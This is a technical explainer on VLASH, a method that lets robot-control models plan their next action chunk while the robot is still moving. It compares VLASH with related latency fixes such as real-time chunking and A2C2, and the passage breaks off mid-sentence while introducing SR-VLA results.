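# VLASH: a method that lets robots plan their next movements while still moving

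## What VLASH is, and why robots run by large models pause

VLASH is a method for controlling robots with large neural networks. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) announced it on 28 July 2026, in MIT News' *Making robots faster by helping them think ahead*. Robots run by such networks usually stop between movements because they have to wait for the network to compute what comes next. With VLASH, the network computes the next batch of movements while the robot is still carrying out the current one, and it plans from the position the robot will have reached by then. VLASH calculates that position from the movements already scheduled. It does not predict anything about the rest of the world, according to Live Science's *New AI technique helps robots complete tasks twice as fast*.

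VLASH comes from Song Han's laboratory at MIT. Jiaming Tang, an MIT graduate student, and Yufei Sun, a student at Tsinghua University, contributed equally as first authors. Their eight co-authors, including Han, are affiliated with MIT, Nvidia, UC Berkeley, UC San Diego and Caltech. MIT News reported that the team would present the paper at the Intelligent Robots and Systems conference (IROS). The 2026 conference was scheduled for 27 September to 1 October in Pittsburgh, according to Newman's *Michigan Robotics at IROS 2026 in Pittsburgh*.

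The paper exists in two versions with different experiments. The first, *VLASH* by Tang, Sun and colleagues (2025), is dated 30 November 2025. The revised version was public by 30 July 2026, when McLeod (2026) reported its main result in *MIT-Developed VLA Framework Cuts Robot Execution Latency by 11 Times*. For the first version, the team ran its robots from a laptop with an Nvidia RTX 4090 graphics processor and gave each method 16 attempts at each task. For the revision, it used a laptop with the newer RTX 5090 and gave each method 20 attempts. The reported gain in task speed stayed at about twofold, but the largest cut in reaction time fell from 17.4-fold to 11.8-fold. The laboratory's project page still lists the older numbers, so a figure for VLASH is hard to interpret without knowing which version it comes from.

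### What the model takes in and puts out

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a large neural network that takes camera images, an instruction in ordinary language and the robot's state, and outputs movements. The robot's state is its measured configuration, such as its joint angles and how far its gripper is open. The observation is what the model receives about the surroundings, mostly camera images. Developers typically start with a vision-language model already trained on images and text from the web, then train it on recordings of robots doing tasks so that it learns to reproduce what the demonstrator did next.

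The smallest unit of output is an action, which is a target for one control step. A control step is one tick of the robot's control loop and lasts about 33 ms at 30 ticks per second (30 Hz), or 20 ms at 50 Hz. For an arm, an action is typically a set of joint angles, and simple motor controllers drive the joints towards them. Each run of a VLA usually outputs a batch of consecutive actions, called an action chunk. The number of actions in the chunk is the prediction horizon, H. With H = 50, a chunk describes one second of movement at 50 Hz.

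Most of the VLASH experiments use π0.5, a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence. Black, Brown and colleagues (*π0.5*, 2025) built it to control two-armed robots on wheels. Its training data included about 400 hours of such robots doing housework in about 100 homes, but 97.6% of the examples in the first training phase came from other sources, such as other kinds of robot and the web. The model could clean kitchens and bedrooms in homes absent from its training data, in jobs lasting 10 to 15 minutes. It sets 18 or 19 numbers at every control step, 50 times a second.

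The VLASH team used two other models. GR00T N1.6, which appears in the revised version, is one of Nvidia's open models for humanoid robots. SmolVLA is a much smaller open model from Hugging Face, which hosts and develops open AI software.

Models of this kind produce a chunk by refining noise. π0.5 starts with a chunk of random numbers and adjusts them over ten rounds. In each round, the network estimates which direction leads towards movements that fit the images and the instruction, and shifts the numbers part of the way. The robot then carries out the chunk produced by the tenth round.

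The technique is flow matching. In training, Black and colleagues mix a recorded chunk $a$ with random noise $\omega$:

$$a^{\tau} = \tau a + (1-\tau)\,\omega$$

At $\tau = 0$ the mixture is pure noise, and at $\tau = 1$ it is the recorded movement. The network takes the mixture as input and learns to predict the difference $\omega - a$, which gives the direction in which to change the mixture when the network later starts from noise alone.

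The inference latency, L, is the time this computation takes from input to finished chunk. It includes processing the images and the instruction as well as the ten rounds of refinement. A VLA can also generate its actions as tokens, one after another, much as a chatbot writes text. Black and colleagues used tokens in the first phase of training, where they speed up learning, then added flow matching because generating tokens one by one is too slow for a robot that has to act in real time.

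Latency stays high mainly because the models are large. π0, the predecessor of π0.5, has 3.3 billion parameters, of which 300 million belong to the "action expert", the part that refines the noise, according to *π0* (2024). In the later π0.6, the action expert alone has 860 million parameters and the vision-language model underneath it has 4 billion, according to *π∗0.6* (2025). Latency also affects robots that navigate, not just robot arms, and Hirose, Glossop and colleagues (2026) treat it as a fundamental bottleneck of large models in *AsyncVLA*.

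### Why models output chunks

Robot learning took up the idea of action chunks from *Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware* (2023), before VLAs became common. The paper borrowed the term from neuroscience. It describes a cheap two-armed robot built for delicate jobs, such as slotting a battery into a remote control, and a small network, ACT, trained to imitate a person steering the arms.

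They had two reasons for predicting many actions at once. The first is that errors compound, because each slightly wrong action moves the robot toward positions that no demonstration contains, where its next prediction is worse. A network that decides only once every 100 control steps has a hundredth as many chances to go wrong this way. The second is that people pause during demonstrations. If a demonstrator holds the gripper still for half a second before closing it, the images from that half second look almost identical, and a network that chooses one action from one image may learn to stay still when it sees them. The team saw robots stall indefinitely with older methods that predict single actions. Predicting a chunk of actions helps because a chunk that spans the whole pause also contains the movement that ends it.

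To measure the effect, the team trained separate networks with different chunk lengths on two simulated tasks, each with scripted and with human demonstrations. The robot always carried out the full chunk. Average success rose from 1% with single actions to 44% with chunks of 100, then fell slightly with chunks of 200 and 400. The team attributed the drop to the difficulty of predicting such long sequences and the robot's inability to react while carrying them out. Chunking also improved two rival methods, so the benefit does not depend on the design of ACT.

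Large models also use chunks because they run too slowly to supply actions one at a time. A model that takes 103 ms per run and produces one action each time would supply fewer than ten actions per second, but the robot's control loop needs 30 or 50. With a chunk, one run supplies actions for many control steps.

The robot doesn't have to carry out a whole chunk before switching to the next. The number of actions it carries out before switching is the execution horizon, K. In the first version's tests on real robots, π0.5 produced chunks of H = 50 actions, and the robot carried out K = 24 of them and discarded the other 26. By the time the robot reached the later actions in a chunk, the image they were based on would be out of date, and a new chunk can replace them with actions based on a newer image.

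### One cycle of a robot that waits

VLAs usually run with synchronous inference, in which the robot waits while the model computes. Each cycle begins with the robot at rest, when the model receives the camera images, the joint angles and the instruction. The model takes L milliseconds to compute a chunk of actions. The robot then carries out K actions from the chunk, one per control step, and stops before the next cycle begins.

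For the robot tests in the first version, K was 24 and the control loop ran at 30 Hz, so the movement in each cycle lasted 24/30 of a second, or 800 ms. Tang and colleagues measured a latency of 103 ms for π0.5 with two input images on a laptop RTX 4090. If f is the number of control steps per second, the share of each cycle that the robot spends idle is

$$\frac{L}{L + K/f} = \frac{103\ \text{ms}}{103\ \text{ms} + 800\ \text{ms}} \approx 11\%$$

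This share depends heavily on the settings, as two other configurations from the first version show. In LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, the team used a much shorter execution horizon. In a speed test, it used a single input image and software tuned for low latency.

| Configuration (π0.5, first version) | Movement per cycle | Latency L | Idle share |
|---|---|---|---|
| K = 24 at 30 Hz, two images, laptop RTX 4090 | 800 ms | 103 ms | 11% |
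| K = 5 at 30 Hz, two images, laptop RTX 4090 | 167 ms | 103 ms | 38% |
| K = 25 at 50 Hz, one image, RTX 4090 | 500 ms | 36 ms | 7% |

On LIBERO an average episode took 156 control steps. That is 5.2 seconds of movement, but Tang and colleagues put the duration at 8.4 seconds, so the simulated robot would have spent more than three seconds waiting. (They calculated these times from the step counts and the laptop's latency.)

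On the real robots the possible saving is smaller. Removing every pause shortens a cycle from 903 ms to 800 ms, which makes the robot about 1.13 times as fast. Pauses of this length therefore only partly explain why such robots look slow and why, as Tang and colleagues remark, researchers often speed up their demonstration videos five- to tenfold. The roughly twofold gains reported for VLASH require a second technique, which merges small movements into larger ones.

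Waiting has another drawback, which the idle share doesn't measure. The model receives images only at the start of each cycle, so the robot can't respond to anything that changes during the 800 ms it takes to run the chunk. If someone moves the cube just after the cameras have taken their images, the arm still carries out all 24 actions towards where the cube used to be. This hardly matters for a cube that lies still on a table, where the pauses only waste time, but it determines whether the robot can do a task that involves a ball in flight.

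ACT avoided this because its network, which has about 80 million parameters, takes around 10 ms per run and so fits inside a single 20 ms control step. The robot could take new images and compute a new chunk at every step, and average the overlapping predictions to keep the motion smooth. One run of π0.5 on the laptop takes more than three control steps at 30 Hz, so a robot that waits for it would have to stop at every step to do the same.

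An operator can change K, but reducing the pauses means the robot moves for longer without new images, and vice versa. With K = 5, the robot gets new images nearly four times a second but is idle 38% of the time. If it carries out all 50 actions, it is idle about 6% of the time, but the arm moves for 1.7 seconds based on one set of images. No value of K removes both problems as long as the robot waits for the model.

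## Computing the next actions while the robot moves

Asynchronous inference removes the wait by having the model compute the next chunk while the robot carries out the current one. The idea is older than VLAs. Black, Galliker and Levine (2025), in *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies*, compare it to model predictive control, a technique in which a controller keeps recalculating a short plan while the machine moves. They also point out that pauses not only waste time but also make the robot move differently from the demonstrations it learned from, so the model has to act in conditions that its training data lack.

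An asynchronous cycle starts at control step t, when the model receives new images and begins computing the next chunk of actions. The robot continues with its current chunk until the new one is ready, then carries out K actions from the new chunk. Before those run out, the model receives new images and starts computing again, so the robot always has an action to carry out.

The inference delay, Δ, is the latency counted in control steps and rounded down. With L in seconds and f control steps per second,

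$$\Delta = \lfloor L f \rfloor$$

For π0.5 on the laptop RTX 4090, the latency of 103 ms gives a delay of Δ = 3 steps at 30 Hz. In the revised version of their paper, Tang and colleagues give a delay of two steps for the RTX 5090 laptop. If the model runs on a remote computer, the delay also includes the time spent sending data. *Understanding Asynchronous Inference Methods for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Agouzoul, 2026) uses published latency estimates to calculate the delay for π0 at 50 Hz. It is one step with an RTX 4090 beside the robot, two with a Jetson Thor (a computer small enough to ride on the robot), and 13 with a slow cloud server reached over 4G.

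Removing the pauses does not by itself give the robot fresher images. According to *Leave No Observation Behind* (Sendai, Alvarez and colleagues, 2025), each action rests on images that are at least Δ steps old and at worst about Δ + K steps old. For Δ = 3 and K = 24 at 30 Hz, that is between 0.1 and 0.9 seconds, much the same as for a robot that waits. But an operator can now lower K without adding pauses. K can go no lower than Δ, because the model computes one chunk at a time and each chunk takes Δ steps.

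An asynchronous robot keeps moving during the computation, so by the time the chunk arrives, the arm has left the position the model planned from. A robot that waits is still in that position, so the plan fits. Tang and colleagues describe the mismatch with two intervals. The model plans the first K actions for the prediction interval, $[t,\ t+K)$, but the robot carries them out over the execution interval, $[t+\Delta,\ t+\Delta+K)$. With Δ = 3 and K = 24, a plan for steps 0 to 23 runs during steps 3 to 26, when both the arm and the objects around it may have moved.

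### Two ways to switch to a new chunk

The size of the resulting error depends on where in the new chunk the robot starts. As the VLASH paper describes asynchronous inference, the robot starts with the new chunk's first action, so every action happens Δ steps later than planned. Black, Galliker and Levine instead skip the first Δ actions, because the time for them has passed, and start with the action planned for the current step. Agouzoul's benchmark also skips them. Skipping leaves fewer actions to run, so K can be at most H − Δ.

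Suppose a joint is at 10° and must reach 20°. The old chunk has two actions left, +2° and +3°, and the model needs two control steps to compute a new chunk. The model plans the new chunk from 10°, the joint's position when the computation began, but the joint has reached 15° by the time the chunk is ready. The table shows how the joint moves from there under two possible new chunks.

| New plan, made from 10° | Run whole from 15° | First two actions skipped |
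|---|---|---|
| +2, +3, +3, +2 | 17, 20, 23, **25°** | 18, **20°** |
| +4, +4, +1, +1 | 19, 23, 24, **25°** | 16, **17°** |

Running the whole plan overshoots by 5° in both cases, because the joint moves 5° under the old chunk and then the full 10° of the new plan. Skipping works for the plan that begins with +2 and +3, because the joint made those same movements during the delay. For the plan that begins with +4 and +4, skipping removes 8° of movement when the joint has moved only 5°, so the joint stops 3° short.

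These actions are relative movements. If they were target angles, the joint would end at 20° in every case, but the mismatch would make it jerk. The first plan would be 12°, 15°, 18°, 20°, and running all of it would pull the joint back from 15° to 12°. The other plan would be 14°, 18°, 19°, 20°. Skipping its first two targets would make the joint jump 4°, from 15° to 19°, in a step for which the model had planned 1°.

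Xie, Wen and colleagues (2026) tested the skipping rule in *DynamicVLA*, using a model built for grasping moving objects. In simulation, their robot succeeded in 47.06% of trials when it skipped the outdated actions and in 39.72% when it did not. Skipping also helped a robot that waited for the model, raising success from 30.27% to 36.11%. In that case only the objects moved during the computation, and the arm stayed still, so the benefit can't come from the arm's position alone. The result favours skipping for plans that start from the old position. It doesn't show whether skipping would help VLASH, whose plans start from the position at the moment of switching so that the first action is the right one to run.

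Skipping puts the new actions at the right time, but it works well only if the old and new plans match over the steps in between, and often they don't. The model starts each chunk from fresh random noise, and many tasks can be done in more than one way. Black, Galliker and Levine illustrate this with an arm approaching an obstacle, where the old chunk takes the arm over it and the new chunk takes it underneath. The new chunk arrives seven steps after the model started computing. By then the arm is well on its way over, and switching would require a sudden, very large acceleration.

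### Switching without a correction

Naive asynchronous inference switches to a new chunk as soon as it is ready, despite these jumps. Tang and colleagues cite the system in *SmolVLA* (2025) as an example. A program on the robot keeps a queue of actions and takes one off at every control step. When the remaining share of the chunk falls below a threshold g, this program sends new images to a second program, which runs the model and may be on another computer.

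With g = 0, the queue empties before the robot requests more actions, which amounts to synchronous inference. With g = 1, the robot sends images at every control step, which takes a lot of computation. With g = 0.7, the model starts after the robot has used about 30% of the chunk. To keep the queue from emptying, g must be at least about Δ/H, which is 0.06 for a delay (Δ) of three steps and a chunk (H) of 50 actions. The robot also discards an observation if its joints have hardly moved since the previous one, unless the queue is empty.

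The system is slightly more elaborate than Tang and colleagues suggest. Where the old and new chunks cover the same control steps, its algorithm merges them with a combining function. This is equivalent to naive switching only if the function keeps the new actions and drops the old ones.

One way to combine the chunks is to average them, as ACT does. This softens the jump between them, but the average of two good actions can be a bad one. If one chunk goes over an obstacle and the other goes under it, their average can lead straight into it. In tests on real robots with 100 or 200 ms of added delay, Black, Galliker and Levine found that averaging caused oscillations strong enough to trigger the robot's protective stop.

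Naive switching therefore removes only the pauses. It needs no retraining and doesn't make each run of the model slower, but the plan is still based on old images and the old robot state, and nothing ensures that it continues smoothly from the current movement.

### Real-time chunking

Black, Galliker and Levine propose real-time chunking (RTC), which makes the new chunk continue the old one. They treat the problem as inpainting, an image-editing technique in which a model fills in a missing part of a picture to match the rest. RTC works without retraining on existing models that generate actions by refining noise, including π0.5.

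While the model computes a new chunk, the robot carries out the next Δ actions of the old one. RTC fixes those actions as the start of the new chunk, and the model fills in the rest. The exact delay isn't known in advance, so the system forecasts it using the longest of its recent delays. Once the new chunk is ready, the robot skips the fixed actions because it has just carried them out.

In the joint example, the fixed part is +2, +3. A plan of +4, +4, +1, +1 doesn't match it, so RTC steers the model towards one that covers the remaining 5° after the switch, such as +2, +3, +3, +2.

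Fixing only the committed actions often proved too weak, particularly when the delay was short. The model could still produce a chunk that changed strategy just after the fixed part. RTC therefore also uses the old actions beyond it, as a guide that the model may depart from. Each action i in the new chunk, counted from zero, gets a weight that sets how closely it should match the old chunk:

$$W_i = \begin{cases} 1 & i < \Delta \\ c_i\,\dfrac{e^{c_i}-1}{e-1} & \Delta \le i < H-K \\ 0 & i \ge H-K \end{cases} \qquad c_i = \frac{H-K-i}{H-K-\Delta+1}$$

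The weight is 1 for the committed actions and 0 for the last K actions, which extend past the end of the old chunk. In between, it falls steadily. The paper calls this scheme soft masking. For a chunk of 16 actions with Δ = 4 and K = 5, the first four weights are 1, the fifth is 0.71, and the eleventh is 0.01. The next few actions therefore stay close to the old plan, while new images can influence later actions more.

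RTC applies the weights during the refinement of noise. Let $A^\tau$ be the partly refined chunk and $v$ the direction from noise towards finished movements, which is the difference ω − a from the earlier formula with its sign reversed. In each round, RTC first estimates the finished chunk that the present direction would lead to:

$$\hat{A} = A^\tau + (1-\tau)\,v$$

It then compares this estimate with the old actions, $Y$, and bends the direction to reduce the difference:

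$$v_{\text{guided}} = v + \min\!\left(\beta,\ \frac{1-\tau}{\tau\, r_\tau^2}\right)(Y-\hat{A})^{\top}\,\mathrm{diag}(W)\,\frac{\partial \hat{A}}{\partial A^\tau}, \qquad r_\tau^2 = \frac{(1-\tau)^2}{\tau^2+(1-\tau)^2}$$

The term $Y-\hat{A}$ measures how far the estimate is from the old chunk, and the weights in $W$ determine how much each action's difference counts. The derivative $\partial \hat{A}/\partial A^\tau$ converts a desired change in the finished chunk into a change in the partly refined one. The factor in front sets the strength of the correction. It would be infinite in the first round, where τ = 0, so Black, Galliker and Levine cap it at β = 5. They use five rounds, and the factor never exceeds 4.25 after the first, so the cap affects only that round. Much higher caps made the generated chunks diverge.

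RTC takes extra computation because it needs the derivative. To compute it, the system runs a backward pass through the network in every round, working from the output to the input as in training. A backward pass takes about twice as much computation as a forward one, so according to Agouzoul the refinement rounds take three times the usual computation. The total rises less because the model processes the images only once per chunk. For SmolVLA, which spends most of its computation on the images, the increase is about 20%. For π0.5, Black, Galliker and Levine measured 97 ms with RTC and 76 ms without. The extra time also works against the method's purpose, since a longer delay commits the robot to more old actions.

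Bidirectional decoding also keeps chunks consistent without retraining, by generating many candidates and selecting the best match. It avoids the backward pass, but in the RTC paper's simulations it had to generate 64 chunks for each decision.

RTC makes consecutive chunks join more smoothly, but the model still plans from the images and robot state at step t, which are out of date by the time the new actions start. The robot also carries out the committed actions even if an object moves in the meantime. These actions do give the model some indirect information about where the arm is heading.

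### Learning to continue a chunk

*Training-Time Action Conditioning for Efficient Real-Time Chunking* (Black, Ren and colleagues, 2025) removes the backward pass by training the model to continue a chunk that has already begun.

For each training example, they draw a random delay Δ and leave the first Δ recorded actions clean. They mix noise into the remaining actions as usual. The network receives both parts, but training scores only its output for the noisy part:

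$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\sum_{i=\Delta}^{H-1}\big\lVert v_i - (\omega_i - a_i)\big\rVert^2$$

Here $v_i$ is the network's output for action i. Its target is ω − a, following the original sign convention. The sum starts at Δ because the clean actions are given and the model has nothing to learn from reproducing them. Ordinary flow matching uses a single τ for the whole chunk. To mark which actions are clean, the team instead gave each action its own τ and set it to 1 for the clean ones. This adds no learnable parameters.

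On the robot, the committed actions from the old chunk replace the clean recorded ones. The model refines the remaining actions as usual, without comparing them to the old chunk or computing a derivative.

This fix moves the extra work to training. For tests on real robots, Black, Ren and colleagues fine-tuned π0.6 for 8,000 training steps on each task, the same amount they gave the model for ordinary RTC. The fix therefore adds little work for developers who would fine-tune a model anyway, though they have to choose a range of delays in advance. The team drew delays from 0 to 10 steps, which covers latencies up to 200 ms at 50 Hz.

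Training-time RTC also gives up the soft mask. The model receives only the Δ committed actions and has no access to the rest of the old plan, which could have shown which route the robot was taking. *Action-Prior Denoising for Smooth Real-Time Chunking* (2026) brings the gradual weighting back by changing τ for each action according to its weight $w_i$:

$$\tilde{\tau}_i = w_i + (1-w_i)\,\tau$$

A committed action has weight 1 and is treated as clean throughout refinement. An action with weight 0 is refined as usual, and actions with weights in between start partly refined. *Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking* (2026) also uses training to address the problem, adds no computation at run time, and can be combined with run-time corrections.

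The model still plans from images that are just as old. Like the original RTC, the training-time version makes a chunk continue smoothly from movements the robot has already committed to. VLASH also uses these movements, but it gives the model the position they lead to instead of the list of actions.

### Correcting every action

Even when two chunks fit together well, the robot follows each one without using new images until the next chunk takes over. Sendai and colleagues address this with A2C2 (Asynchronous Action Chunk Correction), which leaves the large model unchanged and adds a small network that adjusts every action just before the robot carries it out.

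Suppose the large model made its plan at step t and the robot is about to carry out the action for step t + k. The small network, $c$, receives the newest observation and outputs a correction to the planned action:

$$a^{\text{exec}}_{t+k} = a^{\text{base}}_{t+k} + c\big(o_{t+k},\ a^{\text{base}}_{t+k},\ p_k,\ z,\ \ell\big)$$

It also receives the instruction ℓ, some of the large model's internal features z, and the action's position in the chunk, encoded as $p_k = (\sin(2\pi k/H),\ \cos(2\pi k/H))$. The position matters because later actions are based on older images and may need larger corrections.

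In the example where skipping leaves the joint 3° short, the joint is at 15° with two actions of +1 left. A correction network that receives the joint's current angle could enlarge those two actions to make up the missing 3°. RTC would try to prevent the inconsistent plan, whereas A2C2 repairs it while the robot is moving.

To train the correction network, Sendai and colleagues ran the trained large model on recorded demonstrations and stored the chunks it produced. They paired each of the demonstrator's actions with the model's predictions for the same moment, including predictions made several steps earlier. The correction network learned the difference between the demonstrator's action and the model's prediction. Training needs no new demonstrations and took about four hours for SmolVLA.

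The correction network for SmolVLA has 32 million parameters, compared with SmolVLA's 450 million. On a laptop RTX 5080, it took 4.7 ms per run, while SmolVLA took 101 ms, so it fits easily inside a control step. But Agouzoul calculated that 50 corrections, one for each action in a chunk, raise the total computation to 1.75 times that of the large model alone. This is a larger increase than RTC causes for SmolVLA, even though each correction adds almost no delay. The robot also has to encode new images at every step.

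A2C2 is the only one of these repairs that can use new images to change an action in a chunk already under way. It still relies on the old plan and the large model's old features. It can correct a reach by a few degrees, but choosing another object or route has to wait for the large model. Sendai and colleagues tested the method in simulation and list unfamiliar situations and more complex instructions as open questions.

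*VLA-Corrector* (2026) uses new images more sparingly. While the robot carries out a chunk, a small added model checks whether the scene is developing as expected. If it detects a persistent deviation, the system cuts the chunk short and has the large model plan again. K therefore varies, and the robot can follow a long chunk when no such deviation occurs.

### Making the model faster

All of these methods work around the delay. A faster model shortens it, so the arm moves less during the computation and the images are less out of date.

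Xie and colleagues combine a small model with the skipping rule. DynamicVLA has 0.4 billion parameters and processes images with a convolutional network, which compresses several camera views efficiently. Replacing this network with a transformer, the more usual choice, raised the time per chunk from 0.226 to 0.523 seconds and lowered the success rate in simulation from 47.06% to 28.89%.

The model starts on a new chunk as soon as it finishes the last one. At 25 Hz, 0.226 seconds is about six control steps, so the robot skips the first six of a chunk's 20 actions and has 14 left. Those have to last until another chunk arrives six steps later. In general, the system avoids pauses only if

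$$H \ge 2\Delta$$

The slower image network does not meet this condition because its delay of about 13 steps leaves only seven usable actions to cover the next 13 steps. Success therefore probably drops because the robot runs out of actions as well as because it works from older images. Xie and colleagues found the same limit when they added the method to other models. It clearly helped SmolVLA but did little for the slower π0.5.

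Fewer parameters don't guarantee a short delay. DynamicVLA takes more than twice as long per chunk on an RTX A6000 as the much larger π0.5 does in the laptop test from the first version of VLASH, though the two measurements differ in hardware, software and image inputs, which all affect latency. Small models also have a more limited capacity to interpret scenes and instructions. Xie and colleagues describe balancing this understanding against speed as an unsolved problem.

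*RDT2* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) keeps a large model but shortens the refinement of noise into actions. It combines a vision-language model of 7 billion parameters with an action expert of 400 million, which normally needs five rounds of refinement to produce a chunk. The team used distillation to train a copy of the expert to reach the same result in one round. Both networks start from the same noise, and training reduces the difference between their outputs. This adds a stage of training but doesn't require a smaller vision-language model. In the team's speed comparison, the distilled model produced chunks more often than π0.5, despite being more than twice its size.

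Distillation and other ways of cutting the number of rounds still leave at least one run of the network. Black, Galliker and Levine argue that the robot needs some form of asynchronous inference as long as that run takes longer than a control step, which is 20 ms at 50 Hz. Agouzoul's table lists 3.2 ms for π0 on Nvidia's B100 data-centre processor, but that figure is an estimate from the hardware's capabilities. In the revised VLASH paper, π0.5 took 23.2 ms on an H100, an earlier data-centre processor, even with a single image and optimised software.

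## Predicting where the robot will be

At control step t, VLASH gives the model the current camera images and the instruction as usual, but replaces the robot's current state with an estimate of its state at step t + Δ, when the new chunk of actions will take over. VLASH can calculate this estimate because the old chunk already contains the actions for those Δ steps.

The calculation, called state roll-forward, depends on what the actions stand for. A relative action is a movement, such as +2°, so the estimate is the current state plus all the pending movements:

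$$\hat{s}_{t+\Delta} = s_t + \sum_{k=0}^{\Delta-1} a_{t+k}$$

Here $s_t$ is the measured state and $a_{t+k}$ are the pending actions from the old chunk. An absolute action is a target, such as 12°. In that case the last pending target is itself the estimate, because it is where the robot should be at the switch:

$$\hat{s}_{t+\Delta} = a_{t+\Delta-1}$$

The revised version of the paper covers both kinds of action.

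The joint in the earlier example is at 10° when the model starts computing, must reach 20°, and still has movements of +2° and +3° left from its old chunk. Roll-forward gives 10 + 2 + 3 = 15°. A model that receives 15° as the joint's position plans only the remaining 5°, for instance as +3° and +2°. When this chunk is ready, the joint has reached 15°, and the new actions move it to 18° and then 20°. With absolute actions, the pending targets are 12° and 15°, the estimate is still 15°, and the new targets are 18° and 20°. In both cases, the robot can run the new chunk from its first action without overshooting.

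The estimate, like the measured state, includes the arm's position but not its speed. A joint moving 3° per step just before the switch could get a new plan that starts at 1° per step. Training-time RTC gives the model the pending actions, which contain the speed. With VLASH, a smooth transition between plans depends more on what the model has learned from demonstrations about how the arm usually moves from that position.

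The model's inputs also come from different moments. In the example, the image shows the joint at 10° while the state gives 15°, so the model has to take the arm's position from the state and the positions of objects from the image. The formulas contain only the robot's state and actions, although MIT News wrote that VLASH also predicts the environment.

### One cycle with VLASH

The estimate is useful only if it looks the right number of steps ahead. In the revised version, Tang and colleagues choose this number from the latency they measure on the computer that will run the model. The laptop's 103 ms latency requires four steps, because three steps at 30 Hz last only 100 ms. The new chunk arrives 3 ms too late to supply the next action, so the robot needs a fourth action from the old chunk. In the first version's robot tests, the team set the delay to four steps.

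With that delay and an execution horizon of K = 24, one cycle runs as follows:

1. When the robot has carried out 20 of the 24 actions, the control program takes new images and reads the robot's state.
2. The program adds the four remaining actions to that state. If the actions are absolute, it takes the last of the four targets instead.
3. The model receives the images, the instruction and the estimated state, and starts computing.
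4. The robot carries out the four remaining actions, which takes 133 ms. The new chunk is ready after 103 ms.
5. The robot switches to the first action of the new chunk. After 20 actions, the cycle starts again.

In this example the chunk is ready 30 ms early. This does no harm if the robot still switches at the planned moment, because the estimate is for that moment. A late chunk is worse, because the robot must either pause or continue with old actions that carry it past the estimated position. Agouzoul notes that the delay on real robots varies with processor load, the network and the complexity of the input, whereas the benchmark held it fixed. An operator could allow for this with a larger offset, but each extra step at 30 Hz makes the images 33 ms older at the switch.

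Roll-forward takes almost no computation. π0.5 sets at most 19 numbers per control step, so adding four pending actions to the current state takes at most 76 additions. Latency stays the same because the estimate is the same size as the measured state it replaces and the model still runs once per chunk. For SmolVLA, Agouzoul counted 551 billion operations per chunk both with and without VLASH. Tang and colleagues told Live Science that the method needs no separate prediction model or extra inference step. It does require fine-tuning before the robot is put to work.

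### When the robot misses its targets

Both formulas assume that the robot moves as commanded. Tang and colleagues write that the current state and the pending actions determine the state at the switch. *DSDyn-VLA* (2026) uses the same idea and treats the robot's own movement as deterministic. Its system calculates the future state with forward kinematics, which uses geometry to find the position of a robot's hand from its joint angles. This helps when the state and the actions describe the arm in different ways, but it leaves out friction, weight and the limits of the motors.

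A real joint lags behind its target. Suppose the joint is at 9° when its target is 10°, and this 1° lag stays constant. The pending actions of +2° and +3° then move the target to 15° and the joint to 14°. Adding these actions to the measured 9° correctly predicts 14°, while using the last absolute target predicts 15°. The relative formula therefore accounts for a steady lag, but only partly corrects for lag while a joint is speeding up or slowing down, because lag usually grows with speed. With absolute actions, the prediction error is larger but affects the motion less. The model still plans targets of 18° and 20°, so the joint still ends up at 20°, and only the first movement is slightly longer than planned.

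Contact can cause larger errors. If the joint starts at 10° but hits something and stops at 12°, both formulas still give 15°. A plan of +3, +2 then covers only 5° of the 8° that remain. Grippers have this problem in ordinary use. A gripper commanded to close completely on a 4 cm cube stops at 4 cm. If that command is still pending when the model starts computing, the estimated state is a fully closed gripper. In the demonstrations, a fully closed gripper may have meant that the grasp had missed, so the model could plan a second attempt when the robot is already holding the cube.

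Even an accurate final position would leave out what happened on the way. *CauSyncVLA* (2026) points out that a gripper's positions at the start and end of a movement don't show whether its path was straight or curved, or whether there was contact in between. Its system updates a model's stored features from an old image, using the commands and measured states since then. On 320 stretches of movement held out from training, the error in the predicted actions fell nearly fourfold when the system used the movements without their order, and more than tenfold when it used them in order. The system could use measurements because the robot had already made these movements, whereas VLASH has to estimate the effect of movements still to come and gives the model only the end point.

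A heavy object can make an arm sag below its target or accelerate more slowly. If the arm is already holding the object when the control program reads the joint angles, the measurement includes the sag, and so does the relative formula's prediction. If the arm lifts the object during the pending actions, neither formula accounts for the weight.

Other kinds of command need a different calculation. A velocity command gives a speed, so the program has to multiply it by the length of a control step before adding it to the state. The result is accurate only if the joint reaches that speed quickly. A torque command sets the turning force at a joint, but the resulting movement also depends on the arm's weight, friction and current speed, which the calculation leaves out. Agouzoul describes roll-forward as approximate for both velocity and torque control.

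The sum also requires the state and the actions to have matching components. In the LIBERO simulator, the state has nine components, for the pose of the robot's hand and the width of the gripper, while the action has seven, for the hand's velocity and a gripper command. Agouzoul could not add them and instead gave the model true future states, which a real robot would not have. According to Agouzoul, a deployable version would need either a small learned model of how actions change the state or a change to the simulator that makes the two match. A learned model would add some training and computation.

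### How well commands predict movement

Tang and colleagues don't report how far their estimate was from the position the real robots reached. In the revised version, they call the estimate approximate for Kinetix, a set of simulated physics tasks. In the first version's tests, real arms using VLASH picked up, stacked and sorted cubes at least as well as arms that waited for the model. So the estimate was good enough for light objects and a delay of four steps, but the tests don't show how large the error was or how much error the model can tolerate. The team told Live Science that it still needs to test the method with unexpected disturbances.

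Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *WoVR+*, tested the absolute formula for use in a learned video simulator where they train VLAs. The simulator has to supply joint angles along with the images, so they use each commanded target as the robot's next state. They compared this shortcut with three small neural networks on recordings from a real two-armed robot with a 14-component state and a 10 Hz control loop. Each method predicted eight steps at a time for 200 steps, or 20 seconds, without seeing the true state again after the start.

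One of the networks learned a correction to the commanded target. It had the lowest error after 200 steps on 75 recordings of familiar tasks, but the uncorrected command did best on 75 recordings of two tasks absent from training. The robot seems to miss its targets in a regular way that a network can learn, though the correction doesn't carry over to new tasks. This favours the uncorrected command as a default for a robot that will do many jobs.

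The test is limited evidence for VLASH. Zhou and colleagues averaged the error over all joints, grippers and recordings, so the result does not separate the effects of lag, load and contact. Their demonstrations also could not reveal a tracking error, because a person moved the arms by hand and the team used each next recorded state as the action label. The command and the resulting state were therefore identical by definition. Measuring the tracking error requires recordings of the robot following commands by itself.

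Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *SR-VLA*, replaced the sum with a learned predictor. It has about 10 million parameters and takes the current image, the robot's state and the whole chunk under way. From these it predicts both the image and the state at the end of the chunk. Because the predictor learns how actions change the state, it also works in LIBERO, where the components don't match. The team tested it with an unmodified π0.5 on one group of LIBERO tasks:

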